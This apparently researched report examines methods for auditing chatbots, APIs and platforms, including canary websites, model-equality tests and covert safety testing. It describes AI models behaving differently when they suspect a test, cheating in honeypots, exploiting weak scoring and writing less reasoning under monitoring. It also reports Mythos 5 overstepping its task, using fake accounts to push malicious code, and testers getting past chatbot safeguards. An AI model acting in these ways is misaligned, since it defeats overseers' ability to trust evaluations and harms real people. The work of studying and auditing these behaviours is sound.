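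1. The researchers created 20 websites about invented people and companies. Each site had ten blanks for details such as a home town or a favourite food.
2. Whenever a new visitor arrived, the site filled in the blanks at random and recorded which visitor had received which details. It recognised visitors by the network they came from and by their user agent, the label with which a browser or scraper identifies itself.
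3. After two months, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the invented people and companies.
4. They compared the answers with their records. If a chatbot gave a home town that the site had shown only to Google's crawler, the information had probably come through Google.

Chatbots sometimes invent details, so the researchers ignored matches based on only one token. The smallest set of possible tokens had 4,761 values, and a site averaged about 592 different visitors. An invented answer therefore had about a 12% chance (592/4,761) of matching what the site had shown to some visitor. The chance that two invented answers would match the same visitor's tokens was about 1 in 38,000 (592/4,761²). These figures assume that chatbots invent details at random, although chatbots probably prefer common ones. To reduce other errors, the researchers discarded numbers and tokens that formed part of a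 longer one.

The researchers traced information from 18 of the 22 chatbots. The other four returned nothing from the sites. They may not have found the sites, or they may have left the details out. Ten of the 18 repeated details that the sites had shown to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. Some of these connections, such as Claude's use of Brave, were already public, but others, such as Perplexity's use of Google results, were not. Six chatbots repeated details shown to visitors that looked like ordinary browsers. Kimi's information came through many different browser labels, possibly to avoid detection.

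This is an unusually good result for an outside audit because the researchers discovered how data reached the chatbots without help from any of the companies, and anyone with a few websites could repeat the experiment. It also shows site owners that blocking only the scrapers AI companies publicly acknowledge won't stop a chatbot from getting their pages through a search engine.

The researchers then took half of the sites offline and added a robots.txt file to the other half, asking scrapers to stay away. Over the next two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots still returned information from both groups of sites. Only Duck.ai stopped in both cases. This doesn't prove that the other companies ignored the request, because they or a search engine may have saved the pages earlier.

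A better test of robots.txt would have the file in place from the first day. If a chatbot later repeated details shown only to a visitor that looked like a browser, someone must have collected the page despite robots.txt. The site owner would still have to find out who collected it, because the token identifies only the visit, and a company may run its own scraper or buy data from another firm.

The researchers also had only 20 small sites and sent all their questions from one American university, so they may have missed scrapers that companies use for other countries or more popular sites. To escape detection, a company could visit a site several times under different labels and keep only the details that stayed the same.

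The answers probably came from web searches that the chatbots made when the researchers asked their questions, so they don't show that any model trained on the sites. Seiden and colleagues suggest running a similar experiment over a longer period to study training. Random tokens would also solve the threshold problem in membership inference. Suppose a site publishes one code picked at random from 1,000 equally plausible ones. With web search switched off, a later model that hadn't trained on the code would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving it a higher probability than the other 999.

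Such an experiment would have to start before the developer collected its data, so it can't test existing models. The developer might also remove the page while cleaning the data, or the code might appear too rarely for the model to memorize it. A site owner could improve the chance of detection by planting different codes on hundreds of pages and testing whether the model preferred them on average, since a preference too weak to mean anything for one code could be convincing across several hundred.

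## Whether companies and models behave differently when tested

The canary websites deliberately gave each visitor different details. A company might similarly show auditors a different page, ad or answer from the one ordinary people get. Internal documents show that one large company came close to doing this, and experiments suggest that some recent AI models change their behaviour when they suspect a test. For websites and paid model services, researchers have mostly shown that auditors could be treated differently and how an outsider might notice.

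### Scam ads in Japan

In 2024, Japanese regulators were unhappy about the number of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, including fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. Meta, which owns both platforms, feared Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Reuters later obtained internal documents that describe how the company responded. The trade magazine Carrier Management (2025) ran the Reuters report on 31 December, and Interaksyon published a longer version, *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026).

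Anyone can search Meta's Ad Library by keyword. Meta's staff realised that regulators were using these searches as a simple test of how well the company dealt with scams. The staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find fraudulent ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. After a few months, a memo reported fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days. A prominent member of parliament said that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan didn't introduce the rule Meta feared. Meta then drew up keyword lists for other countries. According to one document, these lists were meant to "mimic what regulators may search for".

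Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters there was nothing misleading about this. He said that deleting a scam ad from the library also removes it from Meta's platforms, and that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the clean-up "regulatory theater".

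Stone is right that the deletions were real, but they made the searches a poor measure of the problem. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' usual searches find 500. If Meta deletes only those 500, the regulators see a fall of 100% when the real fall is 5%. This is unlikely to have been a side effect, because the documents describe the aim as making such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". The drop in user reports is better evidence of a real improvement, since users report ads they have come across. But the figure comes from Meta, isn't specific to Japan and mostly covers a later period.

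The regulators could have checked by keeping a second list of search terms secret. If both lists had found fewer scam ads, Meta would probably have been removing them generally. If only the usual terms had found fewer, the regulators would have had good reason to suspect that Meta was tailoring its removals to those terms. They would have needed to use the secret terms sparingly. Meta later made its systems re-check every ad that appeared in a new search, so searching for scam ads could itself lead to their removal. It also changed the library to show only active ads by default, which lowered the number of results even if nothing changed on the platforms.

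An audit limited to one country can mislead even if nobody tries to influence it. Meta found in its own tests that verifying advertisers, as Taiwan and Singapore require, immediately reduced scam ads there by up to 29%. But when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its algorithms showed the ads more often to users elsewhere. An auditor checking only Taiwan would have correctly recorded an improvement but missed the harm in other countries.

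### What websites can tell about a visitor

Websites have ordinary reasons to treat automated visitors differently, such as preventing fraud or keeping their servers from slowing down. Some bots identify themselves through their user agent, a published list of network addresses or a cryptographic signature. To recognise the others, a site can examine the browser's fingerprint (the combination of details it reveals, such as screen size, fonts and time zone) and watch how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse.

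In *FP-Agent* (May 2026), Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria examined how well these signals identify AI browsing agents, which use a real browser to carry out tasks for someone. They built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop or post in a forum. Seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, each completed 1,000 trials. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers. The researchers then trained a classifier on 80% of the recorded visits and tested it on the rest.

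The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.82 out of 1 with browser fingerprints alone and 0.999 with behaviour alone. Several agents had identical fingerprints because they ran in similar browsers on the same computer. The students typed more slowly and less regularly than any agent, and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. Some agents filled in a whole text field at once, and all of them scrolled in jumps.

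The near-perfect score probably overstates what a site could do in practice, because the students all came from one university and the classifier had already seen every agent it had to recognise. Wang and colleagues' classifier detected all seven agents, while the bot detection sold by Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, detected one. Many sites therefore probably didn't recognise most of these agents at the time, although they could learn to.

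A site can base this judgment on behaviour, such as typing, only after the visitor has acted. What it shows when it first loads, such as a cookie banner or an AI notice, can depend only on details like the network address and the browser. Later pages can depend on behaviour too, so the risk is greater for audits like the one by Sun and colleagues, whose agent had to navigate to data brokers' request forms.

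Wang and colleagues measured whether a site could recognise an agent, but not whether it would then show the agent something different. Sakib and colleagues provide more direct evidence on that question, since even their best crawlers missed some of the tracking companies that people encountered on the same pages. But people also click on different things and visit at different times, so bot detection may not explain the whole gap. A useful baseline would be how much two human visits differ. If a second person also encountered only 85% of the companies the first one did, a crawler that found 85% would have done no worse than that person.

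Auditors can get such a baseline by having two people repeat a random sample of the crawler's visits, from the same place and at about the same time. They should also count the sites that blocked the crawler separately. Auditors can't tell from a blocked visit whether a notice was present, and leaving these sites out could bias the result if they are less compliant than the rest.

### Whether an API serves the advertised model

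Developers often pay to use a language model through an API, which lets their software send it questions. Several providers may offer the same open model, and customers usually can't see which version they are getting. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines model substitution as serving a different model from the one advertised. A provider might do this to save money, for example by using a smaller model or a quantised one, which stores each weight with fewer bits. It might also redirect requests when the advertised model is overloaded. The second motive is less objectionable, but a researcher who relied on the advertised model would still get results from the wrong one.

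Asking a model what it is reveals little about which version is running. In tests by Cai and colleagues, models could often name their family, such as Gemma, but they correctly answered fewer than 5% of direct questions about their size or quantisation. The researchers also trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of its quantised version, and these did no better than chance. Similar classifiers had reached about 98% accuracy at telling entirely different models apart.

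A model equality test compares many answers statistically. It starts from the assumption that the API and a trusted copy of the advertised model are equally likely to give any particular answer to a question, and looks for evidence against it. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, propose a version that works like this:

1. The auditor takes 100 prompts from real conversations and sends each one once to the API and 100 times to the trusted copy, with the same settings.
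2. The trusted copy scores every answer. For each token, it lists all possible next tokens from most to least likely and notes the position of the one actually used. The score is the average logarithm of these positions, so an answer full of words the trusted copy finds unlikely gets a high score.
3. The auditor calculates where the API's answer ranks among the 100 answers from the trusted copy. If it scores higher than 73 of them and ties with 4, its rank is a random number between 0.73 and 0.77.
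4. The auditor does this for all 100 prompts. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about ten in each tenth of the range. With a different model, they may bunch together.
5. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven the ranks are. The auditor concludes that the models differ if a result at least this uneven would occur less than 5% of the time with identical models.

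With *n* ranks sorted from lowest to highest, and r_(i) as the *i*-th of them, the measure in the last step is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i))²

If 100 ranks are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, ω² is about 0.001. It rises to about 0.33 if they are spaced from 0.1 to 1, and to about 1.33 if they are spaced from 0.2 to 1. The 5% limit is roughly 0.46, so the test would flag only the last case. With 100 prompts, the test can therefore miss a small shift in a model's choice of words.

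Each prompt goes to the API only once and comes from an ordinary conversation, so a dishonest provider would find it hard to recognise the audit.

Zhu and colleagues tried the method on three small open models and their quantised versions. They varied the share of requests that the quantised version answered from none to all, and estimated the test's power, which is the chance that it detects the substitution. The table gives the average power across all these shares, for their test and for an older one called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the text of the answers directly:

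| Quantised version | Rank-based test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 59% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 39% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 5% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 5% | 4% |

The test's power is higher than these averages when the quantised version answers every request, because the averages include cases where it answers few or none. Even so, the test was practically useless against the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma, since it would flag an honest provider about 5% of the time anyway. Power also depends on the prompts. With programming questions, average power against 4-bit Gemma fell from 39% to 14%.

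A difference that 100 ordinary prompts can't reveal is probably too small for most customers to notice, though it might still affect rare behaviour, such as how the model handles dangerous requests. The test was much better at detecting when the provider had secretly added instructions to make the model ignore its safety rules, with an average power of 86–90%.

The researchers also tested commercial services. The rank-based test found a difference in 96% of trials for Llama on Nebius and 99% on Novita, compared with 9% when the researchers ran the same model on a different graphics chip. The answers from both services clearly differed from the reference, but different software or settings might have caused this, so the result doesn't prove that either provider had substituted another model.

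A result for Mistral on Hugging Face's service shows that a detected difference can have an innocent cause. MMD found a difference in every trial, while the rank-based test found one in only 19%. The service had left out the space at the start of each answer. Because MMD compares texts character by character, the missing space put every later character out of line. When the researchers restored it, MMD found a difference in 21% of trials.

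The rank-based test requires running the trusted copy, both to produce comparison answers and to score all the answers. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, but only the developer, or someone it trusts with the weights, can run a closed one. An outsider could still catch a dishonest reseller of a closed model by comparing the reseller's answers with the developer's, using a test such as MMD that needs only text. But if the developer itself serves something other than what it advertises, the outsider has nothing genuine to compare it with. Testing the developer's API every month would show when the model changed, but not which version matched the advertisement.

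Seeing the model's token probabilities would again save the auditor many queries, but not every API shows them. According to Cai and colleagues, in March 2025 OpenAI's API could return the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic's returned none. Consumer chatbots are even harder to test because they usually add hidden instructions. An equality test might detect a difference caused by those instructions even if the underlying model was the one advertised.

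Zhu and colleagues haven't tested their method against a provider that knows how it works. An auditor who tests 100 honest providers should also expect to flag about five by mistake. A flag is therefore a reason to repeat the test with new prompts and ask the provider about its settings before accusing it.

### Models that suspect a test

Even if a provider serves the right model and treats everyone alike, the model may behave differently during a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment, correct or not, that someone is testing it. It matters most in safety tests, where testers often invent situations in which the model could cause harm.

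The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models easier to oversee are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

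The 96% figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 concluded it was in a test 96% of the time, or that it behaved differently in those runs. To predict how the model behaves in ordinary use, an auditor would also need to know how often it suspects a test there and how much that suspicion changes its behavior.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 2% of the tasks it classifies as possible tests and in 10% of other tasks. If it classifies 96% of test runs as possible tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 10%, or 2.3%. If it also classifies 90% of real tasks that way, the rate in use will be 2.8%, and the test will be a fairly good guide. If it classifies only 5% of real tasks that way, the rate in use will be 9.6%, about four times the measured rate. If the classification has no effect on the model's behaviour, the test result will be right however often its output mentions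 being tested.

Testers can measure the effect better by giving the model the same task with and without a clue that it is a test. Looking only at the 4% of runs in which the model raised no suspicion is unreliable, because there may be very few of them and their tasks may be easier or more realistic than the others.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with Claude Fable 5.2, the sister model of Mythos 5.2. The task was a honeypot, a trap that gives the model an obvious chance to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without this sentence and 7% with it. For the older Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%.

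The drop from 34% to 7% is too large to ignore, but peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The experiment tested only one sentence on one task. That sentence may also have worked as a hint to behave well, although Fable 5.1 received the same sentence and its behavior hardly changed.

Fable 5.2's results on other tasks also suggest that an auditor who uses only honeypots can overestimate a model's honesty. On a benchmark of honeypots, it cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with flaws in the scoring, it exploited those flaws. Outside the honeypots, it seemed to overclaim and exploit weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5.

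Anthropic's own measurements come closer to capturing the effect of suspicion. For each conversation in its automated tests, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 conversations and 36% of the Opus 5.5 conversations, this evidence linked awareness of the test to a specific choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because without that information readers can't use these percentages to correct the test results. Outsiders also can't repeat the measurement, because it requires access to the model's internals.

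Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A model can recognise a test without writing this down. According to the news report, OpenAI's agents also wrote noticeably less of their reasoning when OpenAI told them that a monitor was watching.

Chinese models have this problem too. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for evaluation awareness. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had scored close to zero a few months earlier. These scores aren't comparable with AISI's 96% or Anthropic's 43%, because the three organisations used different tests and measures.

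### When a model wrongly believes it is in a simulation

Suspicion that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse, if it decides that its actions will have no real consequences. In July 2026, AISI tested the hacking abilities of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

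Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*) recreated the situation in simulations for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the evaluation, but its justifications were unsound. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief that everything was simulated therefore can't fully explain the attacks.

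Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it thinks the situation is simulated. That seems right, since the model had been wrong about whether a situation was simulated when it mattered. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, because the suspicion may explain the behaviour.

Testers can therefore disagree about whether models are improving. Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 behaved more aggressively than any other model they tested. XenoSpectrum reports that the two disagree about whether newer models did better because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. Either would produce the same good results in a test the model recognises. Repeating the test wouldn't show which explanation is right unless the testers could also change what the model believed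 about the test.

Outside auditors are safest using tasks that real users might bring. An auditor who asks a chatbot whether it is a person looks much like a customer asking the same question. A scenario about an invented company that leaves its secrets unprotected is far harder to disguise as ordinary use. Auditors can also randomly vary the clues that a scenario is a test, as peralice did, and report the results with and without them.

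### Telling tailoring from innocent causes

When an auditor and an ordinary user get different results, deliberate tailoring is only one possible reason, and usually not the likeliest. Each possible cause makes the difference depend on something else, which an outsider can often vary:

| Cause | What the difference depends on | How an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Where the visit comes from | Make the same visit from two places on the same day |
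| Personalisation | The account's history | Compare new accounts with long-used ones |
| A/B test, in which a company tries out two versions | Chance | Send many new visitors of each kind |
| Update | The date | Repeat the old test alongside the new one |
| Randomness in the model's answers | Nothing the auditor can control | Ask the same question many times |
| General bot blocking | Signs of automation | Have people repeat the visits |
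| Tailoring to auditors | Who is asking, or which questions auditors usually ask | Compare the usual questions with secret ones of the same kind |

These checks work only if the auditor changes one thing at a time. If a crawler in Virginia finds no AI notice on Monday and a person in Paris finds one on Friday, the cause could be the location, the date, the use of a crawler or chance. If both visit from Paris within the same hour, a difference could come only from the use of a crawler or from chance.

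Auditors need many visits to rule out chance. If a company is running an A/B test that shows a notice to a random half of its visitors, one person and one crawler will see different versions half the time. If 100 people and 100 crawlers visit, about 50 of each should see the notice. If 50 people but only 20 crawlers saw it, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 such comparisons. The visits also have to be independent. Companies often keep showing a returning visitor the same version, so 100 visits from one browser may amount to a single observation.

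Updates are harder to rule out because the auditor can't go back and test the old version. An update that applies to everyone should change the answers to secret questions as well as familiar ones. If only the answers to familiar questions improve, the company may have fixed those particular problems or tailored its answers to the test. Tailoring is more likely if the improvement disappears shortly after the audit, although companies also withdraw updates that cause trouble. Auditors should save the date, location, account, settings and any version number with every result, since they can't reconstruct these details later.

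Outside tests can show that a difference depends on whether the visitor is an auditor, but they rarely show why. A security team may have blocked an auditor's network address because the crawler sent too many requests, without knowing who ran it. A/B test settings, lists of blocked addresses and release histories could confirm an innocent explanation, but they are usually internal. Proof of deliberate tailoring also usually has to come from inside the company. Reuters could report Meta's aims because it had the company's memos.

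An innocent reason for showing visitors different things doesn't necessarily excuse the result. If the law requires an AI notice and an A/B test hides it from half the visitors, the company has failed to inform that half, even if it never knew an auditor was among them.

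## What outside tests and inside access show about safety

Covert testing is a simple way to stop a company from treating auditors differently from other users. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes and policy questions for Congress, covertly tested popular chatbots to find out whether they would help someone plan an attack.

### Four chatbots and two planned attacks

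After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. It tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most used chatbots in April 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO randomly assigned each chatbot to one scenario and identified the chatbots by letter instead of name in the published results.

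GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, which became public on 18 November, reports that all four chatbots produced a feasible plan, each in less than 12 hours. All four at some point refused, removed information or suspended an account, but GAO got past these safeguards every time. It checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information in them wasn't new, but GAO is concerned that the chatbots turned it into a workable plan within hours instead of weeks or months. Officials from the four companies generally replied that they would keep improving safety.

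One harmful plan from a chatbot, if shown to work, is enough to prove that the chatbot's safeguards can fail. The plan has to be checked because a chatbot can also confidently present one that would never work.

The test shows much less about how often this happens. GAO's testers were persistent and knew common ways around safeguards, so their success doesn't show what a typical user would get. Even for equally determined testers, four tests is a small sample. If such testers succeeded only 47% of the time, they would still succeed four times in a row about once in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The results can't be used to rank the chatbots either, because each faced only one of the two scenarios. To measure how much a chatbot helps an attacker, researchers would have to compare people of similar skill planning with and without one.

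Other tests do report failure rates. In late 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN posed as users planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the chatbots gave practical help in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Claude discouraged it in 76% of its responses. If the testers sent each of the ten chatbots the same number of prompts, the other nine discouraged violence in about 5% of responses on average.

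These percentages apply to the testers' scripts and would change with different ones. They also don't predict how a chatbot will respond to someone who keeps trying. Claude did best at discouraging violence in this test, yet it was one of the four chatbots that gave GAO a plan a few months later. The models may have changed in between, but a chatbot can easily refuse most people who ask directly and still help a persistent expert.

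### ChatGPT before and after Teen mode

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to 13- to 17-year-olds. The non-profit Common Sense Media had already spent weeks testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts, so its researchers could repeat the same prompts after the launch. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers more than 4,000 prompts from before and after the launch, and rates ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The institute is part of Common Sense Media and is partly funded by companies whose products it tests, though it says they have no influence on its results.

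Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay and generally gave no instructions for suicide or self-harm. It was less reliable at getting help for a teenager in crisis, and after the launch it missed more than a quarter of the referrals the institute considered necessary. It fell short of the institute's 95% pass mark on three of the five most serious harms. That mark isn't especially strict, since a chatbot could reach it and still fail one time in twenty.

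Fowler (2026), writing for the institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, gives some of the before-and-after figures. On prompts for which clinical reviewers thought ChatGPT should mention a crisis resource, the share of answers that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and the share that recommended a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. But ChatGPT suggested talking to a trusted adult more often. OpenAI may have deliberately replaced some of the hotline advice with advice to talk to an adult, and whether that leaves a teenager worse off is a clinical question.

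A drop of 10 percentage points is more convincing when more prompts are tested. With 50 prompts in each round, a difference as large as the one between 33% and 23% would arise by chance about one time in four. With 500, it would happen less than once in a thousand times. Teen mode may not have caused the drop, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model during the same weeks. Sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both rounds would help test this. If hotline referrals fell there too, Teen mode probably wasn't the reason.

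The institute also tested the alerts that ChatGPT is supposed to send parents when a child may be in serious danger. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, sometimes for an hour, and no parent received an alert. The institute received four alerts, all for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. It infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

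OpenAI disputes much of this, saying the tests don't accurately reflect how the safeguards work in practice (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). It says many of the alert tests ran before the parent's and teenager's accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Fowler answers that the testers also saw failures well after that, and that OpenAI disclosed the delay only after the tests. The delay also matters to families, because a parent who sets up the link during a crisis may assume it works immediately.

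On two other points, OpenAI and the institute agree about the facts but disagree about the standard ChatGPT should meet. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults, hinting that they were teenagers and eventually saying they were 13. ChatGPT never switched these accounts to Teen mode. OpenAI says its age estimate uses several signals and can take up to two weeks, and that users get some extra protection in the meantime. The test didn't run long enough to show that the switch never happens, but OpenAI's answer confirms that a 13-year-old could go a week without the full protections. The institute also criticises how easily students can leave Study Hours, when ChatGPT is supposed to guide them through their homework instead of solving it. OpenAI says this is deliberate.

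OpenAI's last objection is harder to assess. The company says its own, larger-scale data shows that ChatGPT displayed hotline information to under-18s more often during the test period. That could be true even if the institute's figures are right. For example, if teenagers' crisis conversations rose from 10,000 to 16,000 when schools reopened, and the share with a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, the number with a hotline would still rise from 3,300 to 3,680. No one can tell whether OpenAI's data contradicts the test unless the company also publishes the number of crisis conversations.

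### What a clean result can rule out

GAO and the institute found failures. When testers find none, the limit of about 3/*n* from the earlier example of a chatbot that claims to be human still tells them how common failures might be. To derive it, let *p* be the failure rate and *n* the number of independent test conversations, set the chance of a clean result, (1 − *p*)^*n*, to 5%, and take logarithms:

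n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

For a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a service that handles 10 million conversations, it gives these limits with 95% confidence:

| Test conversations, all without failure | Highest rate still possible | Failures still possible in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 300,000 |
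| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 30 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

If testers find no failures in 1,000 conversations, the system could still fail in up to 30,000 of every 10 million. If they find one failure, that limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of conversations tested, or 47,000 in 10 million.

By the same arithmetic, if none of the 13 accounts in the parental-alert test produced an alert, ChatGPT could still be sending alerts in up to about 21% of such cases. (With so few accounts, the exact formula is better than 3/*n*.) That is enough to show that parents can't rely on the alerts. If eight of the accounts hadn't finished linking, only five would count, and the limit would rise to 45%. OpenAI's objection would then weaken the finding considerably, but parents still couldn't rely on alerts that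 were sent only 45% of the time.

The rule assumes that the test conversations are independent. Testers often write a few scenarios and vary the wording. Suppose they make 1,000 prompts from 20 scenarios, and whether the chatbot fails depends entirely on the scenario. They then have only 20 independent tests, which raises the limit from 0.3% to about 14%.

The test conversations must also resemble real use, or the limit applies only to the test. For example, a chatbot might fail only in conversations longer than an hour. If 1% of real conversations last that long and 5% of those go wrong, the chatbot fails 5,000 times in 10 million conversations. Testers who send only single questions will never find the problem, even if they send a million. The limit also applies only to the test if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result.

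Attackers keep trying until something works, so they don't behave like a random sample of users. If a chatbot's failure rate is at the limit of 3 in 1,000, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Finding no failures in ordinary conversations is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot can withstand a determined attacker. To test that, testers have to try to break the safeguards themselves, as GAO did, and report how long they tried before giving up.

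Testers can get a far better limit by concentrating on the conversations where a failure would matter most. Suppose 10,000 of the 10 million conversations are about self-harm. If testers have 1,000 realistic conversations about self-harm and none goes wrong, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 30 failures among the 10,000. If they spread the same 1,000 conversations over all topics, the limit would be about 30,000 failures among the 10 million. But the testers need to know what conversations about self-harm look like and how many there are, and usually only the company does.

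### Finding a hidden objective

More queries may not help if the auditor doesn't know what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, tested whether inside access would help in that case. They trained a language model to have a secret aim and asked four teams to find it.

The aim was to get high scores from the reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained the language model on invented documents about quirks of reward models, such as supposedly giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of these quirks, and it began to exploit others that it had not been rewarded for exploiting. They also trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

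The teams knew only that something might be wrong with the model. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the aim. They searched the data, provoked odd behaviour and studied the model's internal activity with sparse autoencoders, which split this activity into parts that are easier to interpret. The fourth team could only query the model and did not discover the aim.

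Four teams are too few to prove much about inside access, though this result is often cited as evidence for it. If access made no difference and one team failed for some other reason, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access. The fourth team also lacked both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from its failure which one mattered. The data may have mattered more, because the researchers had planted the aim using documents that described the quirks, and a team that found those documents had most of the answer. A company that accidentally trained a bad aim into a model would probably have no such documents.

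Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, in which access to the weights seemed to be less of an advantage. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, which it doesn't admit when asked. The researchers gave an AI agent different sets of tools to audit the models. The agent did best with black-box tools that used other language models to write a wide variety of prompts. Tools for studying a model's internals sometimes helped. But some tools that produced good evidence on their own didn't help the agent identify the hidden behaviour, perhaps because it didn't know how to interpret that evidence.

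The auditing agent had more success with models that had learned their behaviour from documents than with those that had learned it from examples of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues had also used documents, so their teams may have had a fairly easy case. These results, together with the fairness simulations by Goyal and colleagues, suggest that an auditor who can choose between access to the weights and many more queries should often choose the queries. The same may not be true of access to training data. Better agents or tools could change these conclusions, and all these experiments used models that researchers had altered on purpose. Nobody knows how similar a hidden objective that arose by accident would be to the ones in these experiments.

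### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside the laboratory, deep access is very new. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a team from METR, the non-profit evaluator, "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help people with bad intentions. Instead, Anthropic wants outsiders to study the evidence and publish their conclusions. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, on narrower terms.

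A month later OpenAI described its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which examines an agreed set of questions. The terms differ from those at Anthropic, which have themselves changed since METR's earlier reviews:

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What the company can do to their report |
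|---|---|---|
| METR's earlier review for Anthropic | One internal risk report | Veto it or redact any part |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Internal tools and extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information, but not veto the report |
| Four evaluators at OpenAI | Material within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

The review in the first row is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). Anthropic could have stopped the review's publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

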